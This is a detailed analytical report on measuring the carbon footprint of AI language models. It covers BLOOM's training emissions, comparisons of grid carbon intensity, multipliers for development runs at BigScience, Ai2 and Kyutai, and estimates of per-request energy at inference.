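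### Contracts for clean power

Companies that buy clean electricity under contract usually report two emissions totals. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* defines both. Location-based emissions reflect all the power sources in use at the data centre's location, regardless of what the company has bought. Market-based emissions account for Google's purchases of carbon-free electricity.

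If an operator in a region with a carbon intensity of 394 grams per kilowatt-hour buys enough clean power to cover a training run's whole consumption, the market-based figure for the electricity can be zero. The location-based figure for BLOOM's 690 MWh would be 272 tonnes. Both can follow the rules, but only the location-based figure reflects the local power stations. The market-based figure is based on the power the company bought, and it's a fair measure of climate benefit only to the extent that the contracts led someone to generate clean power that would not otherwise have existed.

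Many such claims are weak on timing. A company that matches its purchases to its consumption over a year can count solar power generated on a summer afternoon against electricity it used on a winter night. For this reason, Guidi and colleagues left contracts out of their estimates unless someone could verify that generation and use matched in time.

Computing's *Built at any cost*, an analysis of the large cloud companies, distinguishes between contracting renewable energy and delivering it to the grid. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all claim to match 100% of their electricity with renewable energy. Yet Google reports higher market-based emissions from purchased electricity than the other two, despite its much smaller physical footprint. Market-based totals are therefore a poor way to rank companies by the emissions of the grids they use. Oracle's total looks low because a significant part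 of its infrastructure is in data centres that its rivals operate.

The location-based figure is the better main result for a model's footprint because it can be compared across operators. A developer who wants credit for clean power can report the market-based figure next to it. The BLOOM study reports location-based figures.

### BLOOM compared with GPT-3, Gopher and OPT

Luccioni and colleagues compared BLOOM with three other large models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, which have 175 billion parameters each, and DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion. The comparison covers only the electricity used for training, because the other developers had not published figures for idle power or hardware. BLOOM's entry is therefore 25 tonnes instead of 50.5. The last column below recalculates every model at BLOOM's carbon intensity.

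| Model | Electricity, MWh | Carbon intensity, g/kWh | Published emissions, tonnes | Published emissions × PUE, tonnes | Electricity at 57 g/kWh, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 429 | 502 | 552 | 73 |
| Gopher | 1,066 | 330 | 352 | 380 | 61 |
| OPT | 324 | 231 | 70 | 76 | 18 |
| BLOOM | 433 | 57 | 25 | 30 | 25 |

BLOOM used a third more electricity than OPT but emitted 25 tonnes, compared with OPT's 70, because the French grid it ran on emits less carbon per kilowatt-hour. At OPT's 231 grams per kilowatt-hour, BLOOM's electricity would have caused 100 tonnes of emissions. BLOOM's lower emissions are therefore due to the French power system and the decision to train there, and are not evidence that its training was efficient.

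GPT-3's published emissions are 20 times BLOOM's, and this gap also comes mostly from the grid. GPT-3's electricity was 7.5 times as carbon-intensive as BLOOM's, and it used 2.7 times as much.

Two rows of the published comparison are inconsistent. For GPT-3, 1,287 MWh at 429 grams per kWh gives 552 tonnes, which is the figure published as the total after multiplying by PUE. The 1,287 MWh therefore probably already include the data centre's overhead, and the figure without it would be about 1,170 MWh. For OPT, 324 MWh at 231 grams per kWh gives 75 tonnes, not the published 70. Neither error changes the ranking, but anyone who multiplies the 1,287 MWh by a PUE of 1.1 will probably count the overhead twice.

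The electricity figures are only roughly comparable. BLOOM's figure is based on the rated power of its GPUs, and Luccioni and colleagues had to infer some of the values for the other models. They also note that the hardware, the model's design and the amount of training text all affect electricity use. The one-third difference in electricity use between BLOOM and OPT is too small to show which team trained more efficiently.

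### The same run on three grids

Carbon intensity also affects how much of the total footprint comes from manufacturing the hardware. The next table varies only the grid's carbon intensity and keeps two figures from the BLOOM study fixed: 690 MWh of electricity, including the overlap, and 11.2 tonnes of emissions from manufacturing the servers and GPUs.

| Grid | g/kWh | Electricity, tonnes | Hardware, tonnes | Total, tonnes | Hardware's share |
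|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2024 average (Lucie assessment) | 21.7 | 15.0 | 11.2 | 26.2 | 43% |
| France, BLOOM study's figure | 57 | 39.3 | 11.2 | 50.5 | 22% |
| Google's US data centre (BLOOM study) | 394 | 271.8 | 11.2 | 283.0 | 4% |

The hardware's share of emissions ranges from 4% to 43% for the same run on the same servers. Hardware and electricity would cause equal emissions at a carbon intensity of about 16 grams per kilowatt-hour. If electricity use were the 564 MWh calculated from the measured power, the three shares would be 48%, 26% and 5%.

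A percentage for embodied emissions therefore means little without the carbon intensity of the electricity. Lucie's near-equal split between manufacturing and operation applies to France in 2024. At 394 grams per kilowatt-hour, everything except electricity would make up less than 5% of the same partition's emissions. Under market-based accounting, an operator's contracts can reduce the electricity entry to zero, which would make hardware 100% of BLOOM's footprint even in a region that runs largely on coal.

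Luccioni and colleagues compared their 22% with manufacturers' estimates that embodied emissions make up roughly 20% to 30% of a server's lifetime total. The similarity only weakly supports their result. Manufacturers have to assume a typical grid and workload for servers they sell in many countries, while BLOOM's servers ran heavily loaded GPUs on unusually clean electricity. Clean electricity raises the embodied share and heavy use lowers it, so the two differences may happen to cancel out.

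The grid's carbon intensity also determines which data are worth improving. Halving the assumed life of BLOOM's hardware raises the total by 43% at 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, but by 4% at 394 grams. On the dirtier grid, a 10% error in the carbon intensity would change the total by 27 tonnes, more than twice the emissions attributed to hardware manufacture. An assessor in France should therefore focus on improving the hardware figures, while one in a coal-heavy region should first check the measured electricity use and the carbon intensity.

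### Whether a national average fits US data centres

When a developer names only the country where it trained a model, outsiders usually use the national average carbon intensity of electricity. A Harvard study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 makes it possible to test this approach for the United States. It covers 403 hyperscale data centres, the largest class, which cloud and AI companies use.

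The team estimated each facility's annual electricity use by multiplying its electrical capacity, which averages 39.9 MW, by the hours in a year and by an assumed average load, 58% of capacity in the central case. They assigned each facility to its balancing authority, the organisation that matches electricity supply and demand in a region. They assumed that every power plant in the region supplies the data centres in proportion to its annual output.

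In *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026), one of the researchers on a study of U.S. data centers gives its published results as 68 to 99 TWh of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025 and 25.7 million tonnes of CO2, with a range of 21 to 31 million. *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a central electricity figure of 82 TWh. Dividing the central emissions figure by the central electricity figure gives about 313 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

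The June 2026 preprint had reached the opposite conclusion about how clean the electricity is. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, an earlier draft by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, had estimated even higher emissions, partly because it assumed a load of 66%.

| | Earlier draft | June preprint | Published study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, TWh | 93.7 | 81.8 | 82 |
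| Emissions, million tonnes of CO2 | 52 | 44.6 | 25.7 |
| Carbon intensity, g/kWh | about 560 | 545 | about 313 |
| Compared with the US average of about 370 g/kWh | 52% above | 48% above | about 15% below |
| Demand in regions dirtier than the US average | – | 90% | about 25% |

Reported emissions fell by 42% between the preprint and the published study, while electricity use and the mix of fuels stayed almost the same, so the change must come from the emissions per kilowatt-hour. The preprint most likely applied the emissions per kilowatt-hour of plants that burn fuel to all electricity, including nuclear, wind and hydro power. It labels its factor of 536 grams for PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, a "combustion" carbon intensity, and EPA's database lists combustion and non-combustion generation separately.

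The numbers fit this explanation. In the preprint, fossil fuels supplied 60% of PJM's electricity. For the region to average 536 grams, the fossil plants would have had to average about 890 grams, close to the level of coal plants, although three quarters of that fossil power came from gas. Nationally, the published intensity is 57% of the preprint's, only slightly more than the 54% of electricity that came from fossil fuels. Plants that burn biomass could account for the difference.

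*Decarbonising data centres*, a report by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, still gives almost exactly the preprint's old result. It puts US data centres at 548 kg of CO2 per MWh, 48% above the grid average. At that intensity, BLOOM's 690 MWh would have caused 378 tonnes of CO2 in an American data centre, compared with the 216 tonnes implied by the published study and 255 tonnes at the national average.

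In Harvard's announcement of the study, *Hyperscale data centers' energy consumption, carbon emissions newly estimated by researchers*, Brownstein (2026) stresses that the facilities run mostly on fossil fuels. Their electricity can still have a carbon intensity below the national average because, of the 54% that comes from fossil fuels, 38 percentage points are gas and only 15 are coal, which emits much more per kilowatt-hour.

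For US hyperscale data centres as a group, the national average is a usable substitute, though it overstates emissions by about 18%. The true gap may be smaller, because the 370 grams come from Our World in Data and may cover more than EPA's direct figures do. The 313 grams are less uncertain than the electricity and emissions totals, because a higher assumed load raises both totals by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged.

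The national average can be badly wrong for a single site. According to Dominici, electricity in Wyoming had more than twice the carbon intensity of electricity in Oregon. The figure for the regional grid is therefore a better choice when the state where a model was trained is known. Virginia accounts for about a quarter of the electricity in the study, so its grid is a reasonable first guess for a large cloud company's workload, but only if nothing else is known about the location.

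Neither kind of average works for a data centre that generates its own power. Guidi and colleagues warn that their data may not fully represent generation on the customer's side of the meter. If a company trains a model on electricity from gas turbines next to the building, the carbon intensity should be calculated from the fuel those turbines burn and the electricity they deliver.

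## Counting experiments, failed runs and later training

The 50.5-tonne figure for BLOOM excludes the other jobs that BigScience members ran on Jean Zay, which together used more electricity than the final training run. Such work adds far more in some projects than in others. In the best-documented cases, the total for the whole project ranges from 1.5 to more than 25 times the total for the final runs.

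### Before and after the main run

Before a team commits hundreds of GPUs for months, it trains smaller models to compare designs. It also tunes hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Some runs fail because of a bug or a bad setting. Researchers also run ablations, retraining a model without one of its ingredients to see how much it contributed. Testing the models takes GPU time as well.

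Developers now call the main run pretraining, because more training, called post-training, follows it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. "Final run" can mean pretraining alone or the whole chain of runs behind a released model, so researchers reporting a footprint have to state which they mean.

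### BigScience's 3.46 million GPU-hours

Luccioni and colleagues counted 3.46 million GPU-hours for everything BigScience members ran on Jean Zay, about 2.2 million of them on V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and 1.24 million on A100s. They estimated the dynamic emissions at 66.29 tonnes of CO2e.

| Process | Electricity, MWh | Dynamic emissions, tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final BLOOM model, 176 billion parameters | 433 | 24.7 | 37% |
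| Trial model, 104 billion | 267 | 15.2 | 23% |
| 1 billion | 159 | 9.1 | 14% |
| 13 billion | 87 | 5.0 | 7% |
| 6 billion | 52 | 3.0 | 4% |
| Other models | 64 | 3.7 | 6% |
| Evaluation | 43 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Benchmarking, data processing and similar | 58 | 3.3 | 5% |
| Total | 1,163 | 66.3 | 100% |

The project used 2.7 times as much electricity as the final run, but 3.2 times as many GPU-hours. The ratios differ because over 90% of the GPU-hours outside the final run were on V100s, which have a lower power rating than the GPUs used for that run. Meta's OPT team estimated that experiments, baselines and ablations roughly doubled their model's footprint.

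Several of the smaller models were also products, since BigScience released them and other people use them. If every model except the 104-billion-parameter one counted as a product with its own footprint, BLOOM's ratio would fall from 2.7 to about 1.8.

The study's total for the full project, 123.82 tonnes, appears to contain a mistake. The team meant to add 73.32 tonnes, of which 35.9 were for manufacturing hardware and the rest for static consumption, to the project's 66.29 tonnes of dynamic emissions. They seem to have added them instead to the final run's complete footprint, since 123.82 minus 73.32 is 50.5, the figure for that run. This counts the final run's manufacturing and static emissions, about 26 tonnes, twice and omits 41.6 tonnes of dynamic emissions from all the other runs.

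With the final run's ratio of static to dynamic emissions, 0.59, the parts add up as follows:

*66.3 dynamic + 35.9 embodied + 39.2 static = 141.4 tonnes of CO2e*

This sum still includes the overlap between rated and measured power that inflates the 50.5 tonnes. Multiplying the dynamic emissions by 1.30, the ratio that reproduces the measured power on Jean Zay, gives 86.3 tonnes for all electricity and 122 tonnes with manufacturing. The published total is close to the best estimate only because two errors nearly cancel. Both calculations also apply a measurement from the A100 partition to work that ran mostly on V100s, and assign the same manufacturing emissions to a V100-hour as to an A100-hour.

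### Two accounts from Ai2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models with their training data and code, has twice measured how much its experiments add to its models' emissions. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the OLMo models of up to 13 billion active parameters. The final runs emitted 312 tonnes, 813 development runs emitted 159 tonnes, and hardware manufacturing added 22 tonnes, for a total of 493 tonnes. About 70% of the development emissions came from experiments with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models rather than from small-scale trials.

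The abstract puts development at about 50% "of that of training", which matches 159 ÷ 312 and makes development about a third of the total. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) misquotes this result as about 50% of total compute, even though Morrison and Strubell worked on both papers.

The error makes the change since then look smaller than it was. Development took 82.2% of GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The 2026 paper calls this an increase of roughly 65% over the earlier share. But in the 2025 study, development took 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%, so the share has doubled.

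| Olmo 3 stage | All GPU-hours, thousands | Final runs, thousands | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074 | 1,285 | 68% |
| Further training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2,481 | 62 | 97% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300 | 21 | 93% |
| Preference optimisation | 67 | 2 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413 | 115 | 92% |
| Total | 8,335 | 1,485 | 82% |

Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, since each has its own settings and data choices to test. That fits the table, where every stage after pretraining has a development share above 90%. But pretraining's share is also well above the 2025 figure, so the extra stages can't fully explain the increase.

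Olmo 3's emissions totaled 4,251 tonnes: 647 from final runs, 2,757 from development, 675 from generating synthetic training data and 172 from making the hardware. The paper describes this as roughly eight times the earlier total, but part of the growth comes from a change of method. In 2025, the team multiplied the GPUs' measured power by PUE alone. In 2026, they also multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and other computing equipment. Applying the same factor to the 2025 figures would raise that year's total from 493 to about 840 tonnes, making the growth about fivefold. The factor may be somewhat high, since it implies about 9 kW per eight-GPU server during pretraining, more than the 7.8 kW for the most demanding job at Brookhaven.

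The 675 tonnes for synthetic data are less certain. The team generated the data on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, but the figure is based on the overhead and carbon intensity of Ai2's cluster in Texas. Data generation still needs its own entry, because it may have emitted about as much as all the final runs together.

### The records of a new kind of model

The highest ratio comes from Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters that the French laboratory Kyutai developed over nine months. Kyutai gave outside researchers its logs of 3,534 training runs, plus totals for the text model Moshi is built on. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to calculate that the project took 3.26 million GPU-hours and emitted 319 tonnes of CO2e, including emissions from hardware manufacturing.

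| Purpose of the runs | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Design and tuning, including abandoned ideas | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final training | under 4% |

BigScience used slightly more GPU-hours, but its final run took 31% of them. One of the reasons López-Rauhut and colleagues give for the gap is that speech-to-speech models were new, so Kyutai could not rely on years of published experience and had to try more ideas at full scale. The ratios within the project support this explanation, because the total was about 6.5 times the final run for the conventional text model and about 40 times for the main speech model.

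Kyutai was also a new laboratory, and nearly all its relevant experiments fell within this one project. An established laboratory can reuse lessons from earlier models, whose experiments aren't counted toward the new one. A low ratio can therefore mean efficient research, a familiar design or a starting date that leaves out earlier experiments. The BLOOM figure has a similar limit, because it covers only the work on Jean Zay.

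Most of the 1,472 failed runs were short, and only four used more than a GPU-year (one GPU running for a year). Thirteen of the 80 ablation runs used more than that. Cutting a few large ablations, or running them on smaller models, could therefore save more than preventing many small failures. Most of the work on ablations and safety analyses came after the final model was ready. Testing models during training used about 10% of the total computing across runs of all kinds.

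The study assumes that GPUs drew 95% of their rated power throughout. Debugging and early experiments probably drew less, so they may account for a smaller share of emissions than of GPU-hours. If they averaged 70%, total emissions would be about 10% lower.

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Developers of leading models have shifted from scaling up pretraining to applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes. The effect on carbon accounting can be seen in Olmo 3, whose models each come in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 98,464 kWh, 17 times as much as the Instruct version. Generating practice answers, which averaged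 over 10,000 tokens, took 87% of this electricity. The GPUs that updated the model spent about three quarters of their time waiting for those answers.

The factor of 17 compares two small quantities, since Think's own post-training used only 6.5% as much electricity as training the base model that both versions share. Counting experiments makes more of a difference. Reinforcement learning took 8% of GPU-hours in the final runs, but 17% when Morrison and colleagues included development.

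The share varies widely across other models. According to the newsletter handyai (*Model Drop*, 2026), 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, a programming model from Cursor, went into Cursor's own later training of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. This probably includes further pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning out of about 53,000, or 1.4%, while supervised fine-tuning took about a third.

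Larger computing budgets may favour reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used small models to look for the best share of a fixed computing budget to devote to reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A model that small is weak evidence for the exact share in a commercial one, but the result is a reason to expect the share to keep growing.

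### How companies divide their research computing

Commercial developers rarely publish run logs, but their spending gives some indication of how much computing they use outside final training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs for models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025, and compared it with the company's reported spending on computing in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public.

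| Company | Research computing, million dollars | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 5,000 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without its video models, the estimate falls to 12.2% (range 6.4% to 23.5%). Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders can learn from them and so skip some experiments, but three companies are too few to test this.

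These shares reflect GPU-hours better than emissions. A rented GPU costs the same per hour whether busy or idle, but experiments often leave GPUs less busy and so drawing less power. For Olmo 3, at least, the difference was small, with development taking 82.2% of GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPUs' electricity. The rest of a company's research spending also includes basic research and models it never releases, so nobody can assign all of it to one product.

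Counting only final runs can make computing use appear to fall from one model to the next when the total rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's. Developing GPT-5 probably took more computing once experiments are included, since projected research spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, though that figure is not limited to research. The 2024 split may no longer hold at that scale.

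### Logging and reporting a project multiplier

A project multiplier summarises this extra work:

*project multiplier = emissions of all runs in the project ÷ emissions of the final runs*

Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers report at least the ratio of resources used in development to those used in final training. This ratio is 1 less than the project multiplier, which also counts the final runs in its numerator. Olmo 3's development took 4.6 times the GPU-hours of its final runs, so the two together took 5.6 times. A report should state both the numerator and the denominator, since the confusion over Ai2's 50% began with an unclear denominator.

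For each job, the team can keep a simple record of the type and number of GPUs, the start and end times, the average power and the purpose, using Kyutai's categories. Whoever launches a job should enter its purpose straight away and mark the job later if it fails. Keeping separate totals for each type of GPU prevents the problem in BigScience's figures, where the multiplier is 2.7 or 3.2 depending on the unit. *From Cradle to Cloud* found that almost no studies report even the number of runs, the total GPU-hours or the method of searching for settings.

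A short disclosure can be useful if its scope is clear. The Indic model's report states that its GPU-hours exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations, so readers know the true total is higher, but not by how much. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states that unreported preliminary and ablation runs for the original experiments used about as much computing as the main runs. Experiments added after peer review used about 4,200 more GPU-hours, while a single fine-tuning run in the original work took only 8 to 24. Doubling the computing used by the original main runs would miss most of the project's total.

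When experiments serve several models, a team can divide their emissions in proportion to each model's final run, or report them once for the whole family, as Ai2 does. Adding the full amount to every model would count the same emissions several times. A developer who starts from someone else's model should also state whether the account includes a share of that model's training. For Composer 2.5, that would be the remaining 15% of the computing.

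Teams with poor records can still recover most of the total by looking for their largest jobs first. Excluding the text model, 13% of Moshi's runs accounted for 89% of the computing.

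## Measuring the footprint of serving users

BLOOM's 50.5-tonne footprint excludes the 18-day trial in which Luccioni and colleagues served the model to users. Each request used about 4 watt-hours (Wh), roughly three quarters of which was used to keep the model ready for requests. Later estimates for commercial services range from 0.24 Wh for a chat prompt to about 600 Wh for a session with a coding agent.

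### BLOOM's deployment trial

The team rented a machine with 16 A100 GPUs in one of Google's US data centres. Users reached BLOOM through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model. In total, 230,768 requests arrived, an average of 558 an hour, and the machine answered each one separately as it came in. According to CodeCarbon's log, the machine used 914 kWh:

*914,000 Wh ÷ 230,768 requests = 3.96 Wh per request*

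*3.96 Wh × 0.394 g per Wh = 1.56 g of CO2e per request*

The article puts the trial's total emissions at 340 kg, but 914 kWh at 394 grams per kilowatt-hour gives 360 kg. The 340 kg figure roughly equals 19 kg a day for 18 days. At 558 requests an hour, the trial's 230,768 requests take 414 hours, or 17.2 days, so 360 kg works out to about 21 kg a day.

Over those 414 hours, the machine drew 2.21 kW on average. The article's lower mean of 1,664 watts covers only the GPUs. Over 414 hours, that comes to 688 kWh, which matches the article's figure for GPU energy use. Memory used another 207 kWh and the CPUs 19 kWh.

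The trial's most useful finding is that the machine still used about 0.28 kWh in ten-minute intervals with almost no requests, equivalent to a steady 1.68 kW. This is 76% of the 2.21 kW average, close to the article's own estimate of about 75%. Using the 1.664 kW average instead would imply that the machine draws more power when idle than it does on average.

The idle draw is this high because the model has to stay loaded. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 GB, which needs nine of the machine's 40 GB GPUs. Loading that much data for each request would take far longer than users would wait, so the GPUs hold it in memory continuously.

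The highest reading during the trial was 171 watts per GPU, well below the rated 400. Multiplying GPU-hours by rated power gives an acceptable estimate for training, but here it would give 2,647 kWh, almost four times what the GPUs used.

The measurements can be turned into a simple formula. The idle draw is 1,680 watts, and the remaining 530 watts, divided by 558 requests an hour, come to 0.95 Wh per request:

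*Wh per request = 1,680 ÷ requests per hour + 0.95*

At twice the traffic, each request would use 2.5 Wh. At 100 requests an hour, each would use almost 18 Wh, with the same model and the same kind of requests. The formula holds if the machine can keep up with the traffic and each request adds the same amount of energy.

### What the trial did not count

The trial's emissions figure excludes hardware manufacture. At the BLOOM study's rates of 0.056 kg per server-hour and 0.0034 kg per GPU-hour, manufacturing emissions for 16 GPUs in two servers come to 0.166 kg an hour. Divided among 558 requests an hour, this adds 0.3 grams to each. Fernandez and colleagues also allocate manufacturing emissions by time in their formula for the footprint of a batch of requests, and they add a share of the emissions from experiments and training.

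The measurement also leaves out cooling. With a PUE of 1.1, about the average Google reports for its data centres, electricity would account for 1.7 grams per request and the total would be 2 grams. The real total is probably somewhat higher, because CodeCarbon doesn't count the machine's fans or power supplies either.

Manufacturing the hardware accounts for about 15% of those 2 grams. If the same machine had run in France, where electricity emits 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, its electricity use, including cooling, would have caused 0.25 grams per request, less than manufacturing did.

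The article doesn't report how long the requests and answers were, so readers can't convert the 4 Wh into a figure per token. The trial is good evidence of how much energy it takes to keep a large model available with little traffic, but weak evidence of how much a typical answer uses on a busy service.

### Batching, length and reasoning

A model first processes the whole input at once, a phase called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, a phase called decoding. For every new token, the GPUs read from memory the model's parameters and the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens.

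Batching means processing several requests together. Every request uses the same parameters, so the GPUs can read them once and produce a token for each request in the batch. This spreads the energy used to read the parameters over more answers, but each user may wait longer. Batching needs enough traffic to fill the batches, which is one reason a popular service can use much less energy per request than BLOOM's trial did.

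Benchmarks can give different energy figures for the same model. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites two measurements of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one at about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour (1.7 Wh per prompt) and the other at about 3,600 (0.28 Wh per prompt). Among the benchmarks the paper reviews, AI Energy Score processes one request at a time, while ML.ENERGY batches requests as a busy service would.

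Length matters as well. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, describe an earlier formula, SweetSpot, for a request with I input tokens and O output tokens:

*energy = a + b × I + c × I² + d × I × O + e × O + f × O²*

The I² term comes from prefill, where the model relates each input token to the others. The I × O term arises because the GPUs read the stored input again for every output token, and the O² term because they do the same for the output so far. The formula's average error is below 2%, but someone has to measure its six coefficients for each model. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues derived a formula that uses a model's published design instead, with an average error of 12% for 13 open models on H100 GPUs. Both formulas cover only the GPUs and omit batch size, so they are more useful for comparing requests than for estimating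 a whole service.

For reasoning models, O includes the reasoning, so it can be large even when the visible answer is short. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) reports that AI Energy Score found reasoning models used about 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning. When Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues varied the reasoning allowance over a fourfold range, accuracy rose with the allowance, but accuracy per joule peaked in the middle and was up to 3.14 times lower at the ends.

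### Google's measurement of Gemini

Elsworth and colleagues at Google had access to power readings that outsiders lack, taken from the machines that run a commercial service. They report that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025.

| Part | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in use | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host CPUs and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines held ready | 0.02 | 10% |
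| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | 100% |

The boundary covers complete machines, including those Google keeps in reserve for busy periods and failures, as well as the smaller models that sort prompts and score answers. It excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside the data centre. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. The choice of boundary and sample alone changes the result by a factor of 2.4.

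Idle machines make up a much smaller share than in BLOOM's trial, probably because a service with so many users can keep its machines busy. In their comparison of earlier studies, Elsworth and colleagues list idle machines as "not included" for BLOOM. That is correct for reserve machines, since the trial had none, but the 4 Wh figure includes all the energy BLOOM's own machine used while waiting for requests.

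To calculate its median energy per prompt, Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. This median can be well below the mean. If a small model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each and a large one answers the rest at 2 Wh each, the median is 0.2 Wh and the mean is 0.92 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then understate the service's electricity use by a factor of 4.6.

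Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of very energy-intensive prompts can distort the mean. The median is suitable for describing a typical prompt, but an account of total emissions has to include the energy-intensive ones. Using the median also makes it harder to interpret their finding that energy per prompt fell 33-fold in a year. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models, including smaller ones designed for efficient serving. If Google moved typical prompts to a smaller model, the median could drop sharply while the service's total electricity use fell much less.

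Each prompt emits 0.03 grams of CO2e, with 0.023 grams from electricity and 0.010 mainly from making the hardware. The electricity figure uses a market-based emission factor of 94 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. With the location-based factor of 345 grams, electricity would account for 0.083 grams and the total would be about 0.09, three times the published figure.

Llopis-Garcia notes that Google's figure is a median for one product and comes without a token count. That omission is the most serious gap. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, asks which model the figure describes and whether it includes web searches. OpenAI has disclosed even less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query takes 0.34 Wh, but did not say what that figure covered or how it was calculated.

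Google's breakdown is easier to reuse than its total of 0.24 Wh. The total is about 1.7 times the energy used by the active AI chips, so someone who has measured only the chips of a busy service can multiply that measurement by 1.7 for a first estimate of the service's total energy use.

### Estimates from outside the companies

Researchers without access to the machines can still time the answers. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, did this for 30 models:

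*Wh per request = seconds × watts assigned to the request × PUE ÷ 3,600*

The time in seconds is the wait for the first token plus the time to produce the rest, taken from public tests of each service. The power in watts is an estimate. For a large model, the method assumes a server with eight GPUs that handles eight requests at once. It takes a typical fraction of the server's rated power and divides it by the eight requests. The table gives some results for three combinations of input and output length.

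| Model | 100 tokens in, 300 out, Wh | 1,000 in, 1,000 out, Wh | 10,000 in, 1,500 out, Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 | 2.78 | 5.52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 3.49 | 5.68 | 17.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 29.0 | 33.6 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 21.4 | 39.2 |

These figures come with token counts, unlike Google's, so readers can see how much of a difference is due to length. The two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that reasoning raises its energy use two- to fourfold. That is far below the 30-fold average from AI Energy Score, so a general multiplier for reasoning is not very useful. For DeepSeek-R1, five times as much visible output raises energy use by only 41%, probably because most of the energy goes into the reasoning before the answer.

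The assumed batch size is the main weakness of these estimates, because the watts assigned to a request are inversely proportional to it. A batch of 4 instead of 8 would double every result, and a batch of 16 would halve it. Jegham and colleagues consider batch sizes from 4 to 16 consistent with the response times, so a short GPT-4o request could use anywhere from 0.21 to 0.84 Wh. Their published margins of error reflect only variation in response times, and their estimates exclude idle GPUs and hardware manufacture.

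The hardware assumed in these estimates is also partly guesswork. Jegham and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o mini's slow responses that OpenAI runs it on older A100 GPUs. Because of that assumption, they estimate that it uses slightly more energy than the larger GPT-4o on long requests, and they conclude that hardware can matter more than model size.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. For a newer model, *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 request with high reasoning, 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. This is close to the o3 result at the same length.

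Test runs on open models can replace some of the assumptions. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* (2026) draws on more than 2,400 runs and matches each closed model to open ones that perform similarly. Its estimates include host servers, idle capacity, cooling, hardware manufacture and data centre construction. Its default settings are electricity from on-site gas turbines, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, and a PUE of 1.45. Comparing its carbon figures with a result for the ordinary US grid requires changing these settings first.

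### Sessions with agents

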